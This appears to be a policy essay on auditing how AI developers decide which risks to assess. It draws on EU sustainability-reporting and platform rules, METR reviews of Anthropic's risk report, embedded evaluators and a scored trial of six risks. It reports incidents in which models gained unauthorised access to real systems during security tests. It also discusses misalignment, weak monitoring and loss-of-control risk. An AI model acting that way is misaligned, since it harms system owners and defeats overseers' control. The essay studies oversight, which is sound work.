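Suppose a developer considers 72 candidate risks, keeps 12 and excludes 60. An auditor can check the procedure from the file alone, by confirming that all 72 risks have a score and that the developer fixed its cut-off before scoring. To check the evidence, the auditor must read the sources behind the scores. If the developer rated election manipulation as mild because of a test, the auditor might find that the test used an older model or only English prompts. But the auditor can't establish from any file that the list is right, because the file won't include a risk that nobody at the company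 thought of. The auditor can only look for mistakes, for instance by comparing the list with other developers' lists or by testing the model independently.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, draws a similar distinction. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the developer did its work and whether its reasoning is sound. In a robustness assessment, they apply their own methods to the developer's safety claims. A confirmatory assessment would cover the procedure and the evidence. A robustness assessment is more likely to reveal a missing risk, if the assessors can look beyond the risks the developer has listed.

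### What assurance of a sustainability report covers

Companies that report under the ESRS need an independent practitioner, usually an audit firm, to give an opinion on the report. For limited assurance, the practitioner mainly interviews staff, reads documents and looks for figures that seem odd, then states that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the report is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the level used for financial statements, the practitioner tests the company's internal controls, checks many more of the underlying records and states that the report is correct in all material respects.

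The opinion also covers how the company decided what to report, so the practitioner has to examine the materiality assessment, though not redo it. That typically means asking how the company drew up its list of topics, whom it consulted, how it set its thresholds and whether it applied them consistently. The practitioner also compares the outcome with what is generally known about the business. For example, a chemicals company that found pollution immaterial would need to explain why.

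The 2022 directive envisaged a later move from limited to reasonable assurance. The Omnibus directive dropped that plan, so limited assurance is now the long-term standard.

The level of assurance would affect how closely an auditor checks an AI developer's scoping. Suppose the developer's file gives chemical weapons the lowest likelihood score and cites an internal test. For limited assurance, an auditor might ask the safety team about the test and accept a plausible answer. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably want to see the results. An audit firm wouldn't normally run a new test in either case, and it would have to hire chemists to judge the developer's test.

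### The worry that auditors make companies do too much

The European Commission wants to reduce the risk, raised in the Omnibus directive, that assurance providers "inadvertently encourage" companies to report unnecessary information or "dedicate excessive resources" to the materiality assessment. A provider who lets a company omit an important topic may be blamed later, but an unnecessary page on biodiversity is unlikely to draw complaints. The Commission responded with clearer instructions on materiality and a new provision emphasising that companies using the top-down route do not have to assess every impact separately.

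ESMA and Luxembourg's regulator had almost the opposite complaint about the first ESRS reports. Both found that companies often justified their decisions poorly. Both complaints could be right, because a company can spend a lot on workshops and consultants without recording why it dropped a topic.

An auditor who nudges a developer to keep doubtful AI risks in scope would often be helping, since wrongly excluding a catastrophe is worse than running an unnecessary test. But a biologist who spends two weeks documenting why far-fetched risks were excluded can't run tests during that time. The records should therefore be proportionate to the risk. One sentence is enough to dismiss the risk that a translation app starts a nuclear war, while a decision to exclude engineered pathogens would need several pages and the test results.

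If a developer takes the top-down route and dismisses all weapons risks in one paragraph, the auditor has only that paragraph to check.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The nearest precedent for auditing a list of risks is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) explains that the Act places special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess four categories of systemic risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to civic discourse and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. The list is not exhaustive, so they must also look for other systemic risks.

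At least once a year, each platform pays an independent auditor to review whether it has complied with the Act. The opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Failing one duty is enough for a negative overall opinion, and many of the duties, such as keeping a public archive of adverts, have little to do with assessing risks. The overall opinion is therefore weak evidence of whether a platform identified the right risks. Even a positive conclusion on the risk assessment itself means only that the platform complied with its duty to assess, and doesn't show that its list of risks was complete.

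The law is part of the difficulty. Hacker and colleagues review criticism that the Act has no core definition of systemic risk, which leaves its meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. It is also unclear whether a platform should assess its whole service or particular parts, such as the system that recommends posts. Critics of the AI Act similarly complain of "risk theatre", in which the obligations give an appearance of strong safety governance although nobody has settled which risks count.

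An auditor who checks a company's list of risks against a legal list won't detect omissions that the two lists share. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act, but argue that both laws overlook interactions between AI agents, discrimination at scale and large-scale hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

The example of Grok, an AI model that produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on the platform X, illustrates another gap. The harm came from combining a model that could make the images with a platform that could spread them. If one auditor had reviewed only the model and another only the platform, each might have considered the risk moderate.

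### Would two assessors reach the same list?

For an auditor to judge whether a list of risks is right, competent people with the same evidence should produce similar lists. No published study appears to have tested this by giving two teams the same file on an AI model. Hacker and colleagues cite a theoretical reason to doubt that the lists would be similar, which Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call the "convergence problem": computer scientists, social scientists, engineers and lawyers can all legitimately identify systemic risks in incompatible ways, and regulators have no principled way to choose between them.

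It would take fairly little work to have two teams independently decide which of the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository are material for the same model, then compare their decisions. Suppose each team keeps ten types, seven of which are the same. Both teams then reject 11 types, so they agree on 18 of the 24 decisions, or 75%. Two teams choosing ten types at random would agree on about 51% of decisions. Corrected for chance, the teams' agreement would be only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement.

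The topics of the six disagreements would matter more than the score. If the teams disagreed about toxic content and overreliance, a developer could settle most of the disagreements by assessing a few more risks. But if they disagreed about weapons or loss of control, an auditor could hardly treat either list as correct.

The closest real case is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had judged in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the catastrophic risk from AI automating AI research and development was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, examined this conclusion using a private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that the risk was low but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

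The two organisations agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether it met the threshold. In a materiality assessment, the same disagreement could decide whether a developer assesses a risk at all. Anthropic had also updated this threshold since its previous risk report, so an auditor would need both versions to tell whether a different result came from a change in the model or in the threshold's wording.

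### What METR found in October

METR earlier reviewed a different part of the same report, which covers the risk that models with unintended goals could cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

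The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

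Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the conclusion but thought much of the support for it was weak, which a simple pass or fail would have hidden. The weakness matters because limited capabilities protect only temporarily. A developer that skipped next year's assessment because this year's risk was low would be relying on limits that its next model might not have. The review also shows why an auditor needs the private file, since the public one gave a more favourable picture.

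Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. Readers still have to trust that the possibility of a veto did not affect what METR originally wrote.

Both of these METR reviews covered a section of Anthropic's report, so neither was designed to check how Anthropic chose the report's topics. The report concentrates on three catastrophic threats and sets aside other harms, such as job losses. It does contain one claim close to scoping, that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic considered enough of the ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe.

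Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about loss of control are generally too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks producing much more concrete evidence is the more urgent task. If a developer instead claimed that it had considered 40 pathways to catastrophe and rejected 31 for stated reasons, an auditor could examine those reasons and look for pathways the developer had missed.

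### Evaluators inside the company

METR's access to Anthropic improved in October. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can redact confidential information.

The first results show how much that exception can cover. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could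 not discuss. Greater access helped METR judge the risk, but it left the public less able to check METR's judgement.

Preparing for outside review can also expose incomplete records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, which found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. When reviewing a developer's scoping, an auditor should ask which records the developer searched, since a correct summary of an incomplete search can still be misleading.

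OpenAI announced its own agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each works within an agreed scope, which could seriously limit its ability to check what the developer has left out. An evaluator engaged to study cyberattacks might have no right to ask why the developer never assessed manipulation.

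Before the October arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

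The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors get their powers from the law, while METR depends on Anthropic for access. METR's record on independence is better than you would expect from Gyges's argument, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on important points in two reviews. Those disagreements are some evidence that an embedded evaluator can criticise its host, but they don't show that the host has to act on the criticism.

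### What the Code requires

The Code gives developers in the EU a more formal structure: the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to assign responsibility for "systemic risk assurance", which means telling the board or another suitable independent body whether the company's risk processes are adequate. A chief audit executive could do this with an internal audit team and, where appropriate, outside help. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for dividing up such responsibilities, and identifies this division as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

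An internal auditor could examine scoping well, because the company can show trade secrets and unreleased models to its own staff. But the auditor works for the company, so a report to the board may never reach anyone else.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test a model unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the developer searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. The search could be, for example, a public call open for 20 business days. The European think tank interface recommended a similar rule, with outside assessment by default and exemptions only after a four-week search. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors, whereas the Code only lists the qualifications they need and has the developer explain its choice.

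The main gap for scoping is that these evaluators test the model for systemic risks the developer has already identified. If the developer drops a risk, the Code does not require an outsider to test for it. After release, signatories must give some evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. One of these evaluators might find a risk the developer did not list, but people would already be using the model.

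Embedded evaluators may also not count as independent. The Code's definition rules out any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, and an evaluator who works in the developer's office on its hardware arguably depends on the developer operationally.

In an open letter of November 2026, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like computing power and test results. Scoping would be harder to verify than either, because training a model uses measurable amounts of electricity and chips, while a decision to ignore a risk may leave no trace.

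### Records that would make scoping auditable

The Code already requires some useful records. A signatory's report to the AI Office must describe how it identified systemic risks and compare the risks with safeguards in place to those of the model at its full capability, which should help the Office see how much depends on the safeguards. Updated reports need a dated changelog. Signatories must also keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment, but they need not compile them until the Office asks. A developer that reconstructs its reasons a year later may, in good faith, give better reasons than it had at the time.

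An auditor would need a list of every risk the developer considered and rejected, which the Code does not expressly require. The auditor would also need several other records, and each record, including the list, has its own limits.

| Record | What an auditor could check | What it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Full candidate list, with the sources searched | Whether the developer rejected a missing risk or never considered it | Risks that nobody thought of |
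| Scores, with sources and the scorers' names | Whether the evidence is sound and applies to this model | Evidence that nobody collected |
| Cut-off, with the date it was set | Whether the developer fixed it before scoring | Whether the cut-off is sensible |
| Reason for each exclusion | Whether the argument holds and what would change it | An unstated commercial motive |
| Dissent | Which judgements were contested and who overruled whom | Doubts that staff kept to themselves |
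| Version history | What changed, when and on what evidence | Changes made before the first saved version |

The candidate list and the reasons for exclusion matter most, because without them an auditor can examine only the risks that the developer decided to keep. Recording dissent takes little effort and helps the auditor decide which exclusions to examine first. If three specialists wanted to test for a risk and a product manager overruled them, that exclusion deserves more attention than one that everybody supported. Staff should be able to record their disagreement anonymously.

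The developer should also show which evidence the public can see. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its pilot risk report to review (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In a March 2026 review of a later model, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence separately. A scoping file could separate evidence the same way, so readers know which exclusions they can check themselves.

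Even with good records, an auditor probably could not re-examine everything. If 3 of the developer's 60 exclusions were mistakes, the chance of a random sample including at least one of them would be 43% for a sample of 10, 71% for 20 and 88% for 30. These figures assume that the auditor recognises a mistake on seeing it. The auditor would do better to re-examine every excluded risk with the highest severity score, along with those just below the cut-off, and then take a random sample of the rest.

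### What a developer may withhold

The revised ESRS allow companies to omit certain information, including information that could be "seriously prejudicial" to their commercial position. This makes sense for a published report. But if a developer could also withhold such information from its auditor, an audit of scoping would be nearly worthless, because the developer might hide the risks it had the weakest explanations for excluding.

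Other EU rules let regulators see more than the public. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can remove confidential information from its public reports, but it must send regulators the complete versions and explain the removals. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the developer's report on each model without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public summary can leave out sensitive commercial information.

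There is a reasonable case for keeping some evidence from the public. A detailed account of how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help competitors do the same, which would be a commercial problem and, if the competitors were less careful, a safety problem too. But Cotra points out that developers learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because private sharing between competitors is legally and socially difficult. Publishing the evidence also lets outside scientists judge whether the evaluators did a good job. Cotra accepts that there are limits to what should be published. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI's models included an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code.

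The conflict between transparency and confidentiality should usually be milder in scoping. A developer can explain why it excluded radiological weapons without describing how it trains its models. As with biological risks, it could publish each decision with a short reason and give the test results only to the auditor. If naming a risk would reveal an unannounced product, such as a robot for care homes, the developer could use a more general name until the launch.

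The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full file before testing begins. This is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor could later use it to confirm that the developer had not rewritten its reasons, and it would not reveal the file's contents to the public.

The auditor should then disclose how much of the conclusion depends on secret material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. For scoping, the auditor could disclose how many exclusions rest on withheld reasons. If only 3 out of 60 did, outsiders could still check most of the developer's decisions, whereas with 40 they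 would mostly have to take the auditor's word for it.

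## A trial assessment of six risks

Suppose a developer is about to release a leading general-purpose model that several hundred million people will use. It wants to use a materiality assessment to decide which of six risks to assess in depth. The scores below are illustrative. Published findings support some, but others are guesses that another assessor could reasonably move by a point.

Every score runs from 1 to 5. Scope goes from fewer than a thousand people (1) to a hundred million or more (5). Likelihood covers the next five years. A score of 1 means below 5%, 2 means 5–20%, 3 means 20–50%, 4 means above 50%, and 5 means the harm is already happening. The financial effect is the developer's own loss if the harm occurs, allowing for the chance that the developer never has to pay.

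| Risk | Scale | Scope | Irremediable character | Likelihood | Financial effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: the model helps someone cause a pandemic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Infrastructure: attackers use the model to cut off a city's power or water for days | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Loss of control: the model escapes human control and causes a catastrophe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Information: false content misleads the public and weakens trust in news | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
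| Jobs: AI puts tens of millions of people out of work | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Vulnerable users: a chatbot makes mental health crises worse, and some users die | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

### Where the scores come from

The likelihood score for biological weapons is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters on human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. With that AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The developer controls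 only the first of these safeguards. At 0.4% a year, the five-year risk is about 2%, so the score is 1.

Experiments disagree about how much models help novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on biology tasks done at a computer. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, suggests that written tests may overstate how useful models are to novices. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about a model released now.

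Smaller attacks on infrastructure are already under way. In August 2026, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against devices that control pumps and other industrial equipment. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) quotes them as calling this "an active threat" and adds that dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions. The damage has been limited so far. According to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), some towns told residents to boil their water as a precaution, and hackers reportedly forced a British power plant to close for four days without affecting the wider supply.

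The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a rough idea of how likely a worse event is. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it comes by 2031, so the chance by 2031 is about 15%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors in infrastructure systems or cyberattacks. A city losing power for days is less severe, so a 20–50% chance seems reasonable.

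The same survey supports a score of 1 for loss of control. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The figures for 2100 are 2% and 10%, so a developer that looked that far ahead and expected rapid progress would score this risk 2. These estimates cover AI catastrophes of every kind but exclude a loss of control that kills 10% of people or fewer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models for their estimates, which averaged 10.2%. Loss of control was named as the main cause in 88% of answers. The models' agreement is weak evidence because they learn from much of the same text, and human experts show no such agreement.

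Damage to the information ecosystem scores 5 for likelihood because it has begun. In its report, the World Internet Conference finds "substantial actual harm" in this area, including a deepfake video, released before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, that falsely showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The risk to jobs scores 3, as a compromise, because the evidence is harder to interpret. The same report cites Bank of Korea research that found employment among people aged 15–29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with industries highly exposed to AI accounting for 268,000 of those jobs. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring.

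The score for vulnerable users has the least evidence behind it. The World Internet Conference notes that long conversations with human-like systems may affect users' health and make them emotionally dependent, but it doesn't estimate how often, so the score relies on an assumed rate. If 500 million people use the model and it seriously harms one in a million of them each year, it harms 500 people a year and 2,500 over five years, which also fits a scope of 2.

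The financial scores are mostly guesses. A pandemic or a loss of control would probably bankrupt the developer. Utilities and bereaved families could sue it, but people who stop trusting the news, or who lose a job because their employer bought an AI system, have no obvious claim against the developer.

### What each rule keeps

Four rules can turn these scores into a list of risks to assess. Two multiply severity by likelihood, one using the average of the three severity factors and the other using the highest. The third, the financial test, multiplies the financial effect by likelihood. Under these three rules, a risk needs at least 10 out of 25 to be listed. Under the fourth, the severity-first rule, a risk needs a score of 4 or more on any one severity factor and a plausible chain of steps from the model to the harm.

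| Risk | Average severity × likelihood | Highest factor × likelihood | Severity first | Financial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Dropped (5) | Dropped (5) | Kept | Dropped (5) |
| Infrastructure | Dropped (9) | Kept (12) | Kept | Kept (12) |
| Loss of control | Dropped (5) | Dropped (5) | Kept | Dropped (5) |
| Information | Kept (16.7) | Kept (25) | Kept | Dropped (5) |
| Jobs | Kept (10) | Kept (12) | Kept | Dropped (3) |
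| Vulnerable users | Kept (16) | Kept (20) | Kept | Kept (12) |

Averaging drops the three risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess and keeps the three that the Code does not list separately. The result for infrastructure is fragile, because one more point on any severity factor would raise it to 10. The results for biological weapons and loss of control are much firmer, because both already have the highest possible severity.

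Double materiality keeps a risk that passes either test. If the developer averages the factors and also applies the financial test, infrastructure returns to the list, which then has four risks. Using the highest factor instead of the average gives the same four. Both methods leave out biological weapons and loss of control unless the developer also applies the ESRS human rights rule.

The severity-first rule keeps all six risks. That is reassuring about catastrophes, but it doesn't help the developer choose which risks to assess.

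### Changing one score and the cut-off

The developer could reasonably give biological weapons a 2 for likelihood. If it ignored safeguards, the experts' figure would be 1.25% a year, or about 6% over five years. It could also use a stricter cut-off of 15 or, under "severity first", require a 5 on at least one factor. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

| Change | Average severity × likelihood | Highest factor × likelihood | Severity first | Financial test |
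|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of biological weapons rises from 1 to 2 | Adds biological weapons | Adds biological weapons | No change | Adds biological weapons |
| Cut-off rises from 10 to 15, or from 4 to 5 for severity first | Drops jobs | Drops infrastructure and jobs | Drops infrastructure and jobs | Drops infrastructure and vulnerable users, leaving nothing |

Changing one likelihood score by a single point changes the outcome under three of the four rules, and published estimates are not precise enough to determine which score is right. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI made certain steps easier. A yearly chance of 1.0% comes to 4.9% over five years, which scores 1. A developer that relied on this estimate would drop the risk, while one that relied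 on the 1.25% figure would keep it, although the two studies cover different events. The paper estimates that the increase from 0.15% to 1.0% is equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

These forecasts all concern AI in general. A single developer is responsible for only part of the risk, so it could argue for a lower score than the forecasts imply. If every developer did that, they might all decide not to assess a risk that they had together made serious.

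Lowering the cut-off does not solve the problem. The developer would have to set it at 5 to include biological weapons and loss of control at their original scores. A trivial harm that is already happening, scored 1 for severity and 5 for likelihood, would then pass too.

The severity-first approach is unaffected by changes in likelihood, as long as the chain of steps remains plausible, but it is sensitive to the cut-off. The stricter cut-off removes attacks on infrastructure from the list but keeps damage to the information ecosystem, because false content reaches more people. Few safety specialists would defend that result, which is a good reason to list some risks whatever their scores.

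### An adapted procedure

The procedure below is an original construction based on the trial. No standard requires it, and no developer has tested it.

1. Start with a fixed minimum list. The developer always assesses the Code's four specified risks. It can add to this list but not remove anything, and an outside body reviews the list regularly.
2. Judge all other risks by severity first. The developer keeps any risk that scores 4 or more on one severity factor and has a plausible chain of steps. Likelihood affects how soon and how thoroughly it assesses the risk, but cannot exclude it. A high financial score is a reason to reconsider a risk that failed on severity.
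3. Score before safeguards. A filter or other protection lowers a score only after the developer has tested it on the new model.
4. Write down the reason for each exclusion, and what evidence would reverse it.
5. Have outsiders review the exclusions before release. They see the full list of candidates and can propose risks that are missing from it.
6. Repeat the exercise for each major model, and sooner if the developer gives an existing model new tools or a serious incident occurs.

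The fourth step is adapted from the Code. When signatories explain to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, they also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A developer could do the same for a risk it leaves out. For example, it might exclude fraud with cloned voices because the model produces only text, and commit to reconsidering if a later version can generate speech.

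The sixth step matters because forecasts of AI capabilities can be wrong by years. Most experts in the biosecurity study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The risk to infrastructure could also change quickly. In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported on research showing that AI was improving at attacking these systems.

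The developer should also compare every model with the same early baseline, as well as with its predecessor. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which developers compare each model only with the previous one or with competitors' models, and nobody notices the total risk rising. If each release makes a pandemic 10% more likely than the release before it did, each increase looks small, but the risk is 61% higher after five releases.

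A developer that repeats the assessment need not repeat every test. Under the European Commission's Code, a developer can treat a model as similarly safe to an earlier one if the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible or harmless differences, and there is no other known reason to expect more risk. The same conditions would work here, provided an outsider can check that they are met.

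### Whether the list would be too long

In the trial, the adapted procedure keeps all six risks. It also adds harmful manipulation, which is on the fixed list and overlaps with damage to the information ecosystem. A developer that started with the 24 types in the MIT AI Risk Repository might keep nearly all of them, since the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave each at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030.

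Testing all 24 risks could make the assessments worse. The Code treats about 20 business days as a suitable minimum for testing most risks. Five teams working in parallel could test five risks in that time, but they would need five rounds, or 100 business days, to test 24. A developer that releases several models a year would be tempted to rush every test, and a thorough study of toxic content isn't worth a rushed test for pathogens.

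The objection is weaker if different risks need different kinds of assessment. The World Internet Conference sorts risks by how urgent they are and how bad the consequences could be. It recommends tests before release for urgent risks whose consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, and long-term monitoring for harms that build up slowly. Pathogens and cyberattacks belong in the first group, but job losses need monitoring because no laboratory test of a model can show how many people employers will dismiss. Ziosi and colleagues similarly find that thresholds based on a model's capabilities are poorly suited to risks that its performance alone does not reveal.

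For jobs, a proportionate assessment might consist of two economists tracking which occupations use the model and publishing the results twice a year. This work would not take time away from biologists. For vulnerable users, the developer would test how the model responds to simulated crises before release and monitor for real ones afterward.

This answers only part of the objection. Different specialists still share a budget, and senior managers can read only a limited number of reports before a release. The procedure also has no principled way to decide how little work counts as assessing a risk. A developer could keep 24 risks on its list, study four properly and write a page on each of the others. Outside reviewers would have to judge whether each page was enough, and they may disagree. In a small company, the long list may do more harm than good, and it might be better to assess the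 fixed list well and add only one or two risks.

### Whether the fixed list does all the work

The opposite objection is that the materiality step is redundant, because the fixed list already includes biological weapons, infrastructure attacks and loss of control. Multiplying scores excluded two or three of these risks, and putting severity first only restored them. The objection is right for these risks, and a developer concerned only with them could skip the scoring.

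The scoring does affect the other three. Without it, the procedure would not require the developer to consider jobs or vulnerable users, and would cover false information only when somebody used it to manipulate people deliberately. Scoring could also identify severe risks outside the six. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert estimated a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. A model that helped a government monitor and censor its opponents could contribute to that severe harm, which the fixed list does not include.

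A fixed list also becomes outdated. When a developer's own tests reveal a new danger, the developer can assess it under the materiality step while the outside body decides whether to change the list for everyone.

The financial test is harder to defend. In the trial it kept only infrastructure and vulnerable users, which the severity-first approach had already kept, so it added nothing to the final list. Used alone with the original scores, it would have dropped the other four risks. Six examples are too few to show that the test never helps, and a lawsuit may still alert a developer to a harm it has underrated. But the useful part of the procedure is impact materiality, with its emphasis on severity, and the financial test contributes very little to the choice of which harms to assess.

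A developer can test whether the materiality step is worth the effort by running the procedure on several models. If the step never adds a serious risk that is missing from the fixed list, the developer could replace it with a short annual review of that list.

### What the Code would require

A signatory to the Code would have to assess three of the six risks in full whatever their scores, because biological weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are all on the fixed list. It would also have to assess part of the information risk, because the list includes harmful manipulation, which covers attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations. This part would include a campaign of deepfakes before an election, but probably not the slow loss of trust caused by millions of careless or mistaken posts.

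Whether a developer assessed the remaining risks would depend on the Code's open search. Signatories must draw on its examples, which include false content, democratic processes, economic security and public mental health. A developer would therefore have to at least consider the wider information risk, job losses and vulnerable users, but could still drop any of them after deciding that the risk is not systemic.

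Job losses would have a fair chance of staying on the list, because more capable models can do more kinds of work, so the risk is easier to connect with the most advanced capabilities. The risk to vulnerable users is the most likely to drop off the list. Older and weaker chatbots can also make people emotionally dependent, so a developer could argue that this risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. That argument would not matter under the adapted procedure, because the developer would assess how badly its own model could hurt people, whether or not a weaker model could hurt them too.

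After assessing a systemic risk, a signatory to the Code must decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If it is not, the signatory cannot go ahead with the release. The adapted procedure only produces a list, so a developer in the EU would do best to use it within the Code's open search, where its results would lead to those duties. A developer elsewhere would need to make a similar commitment in its own safety framework.
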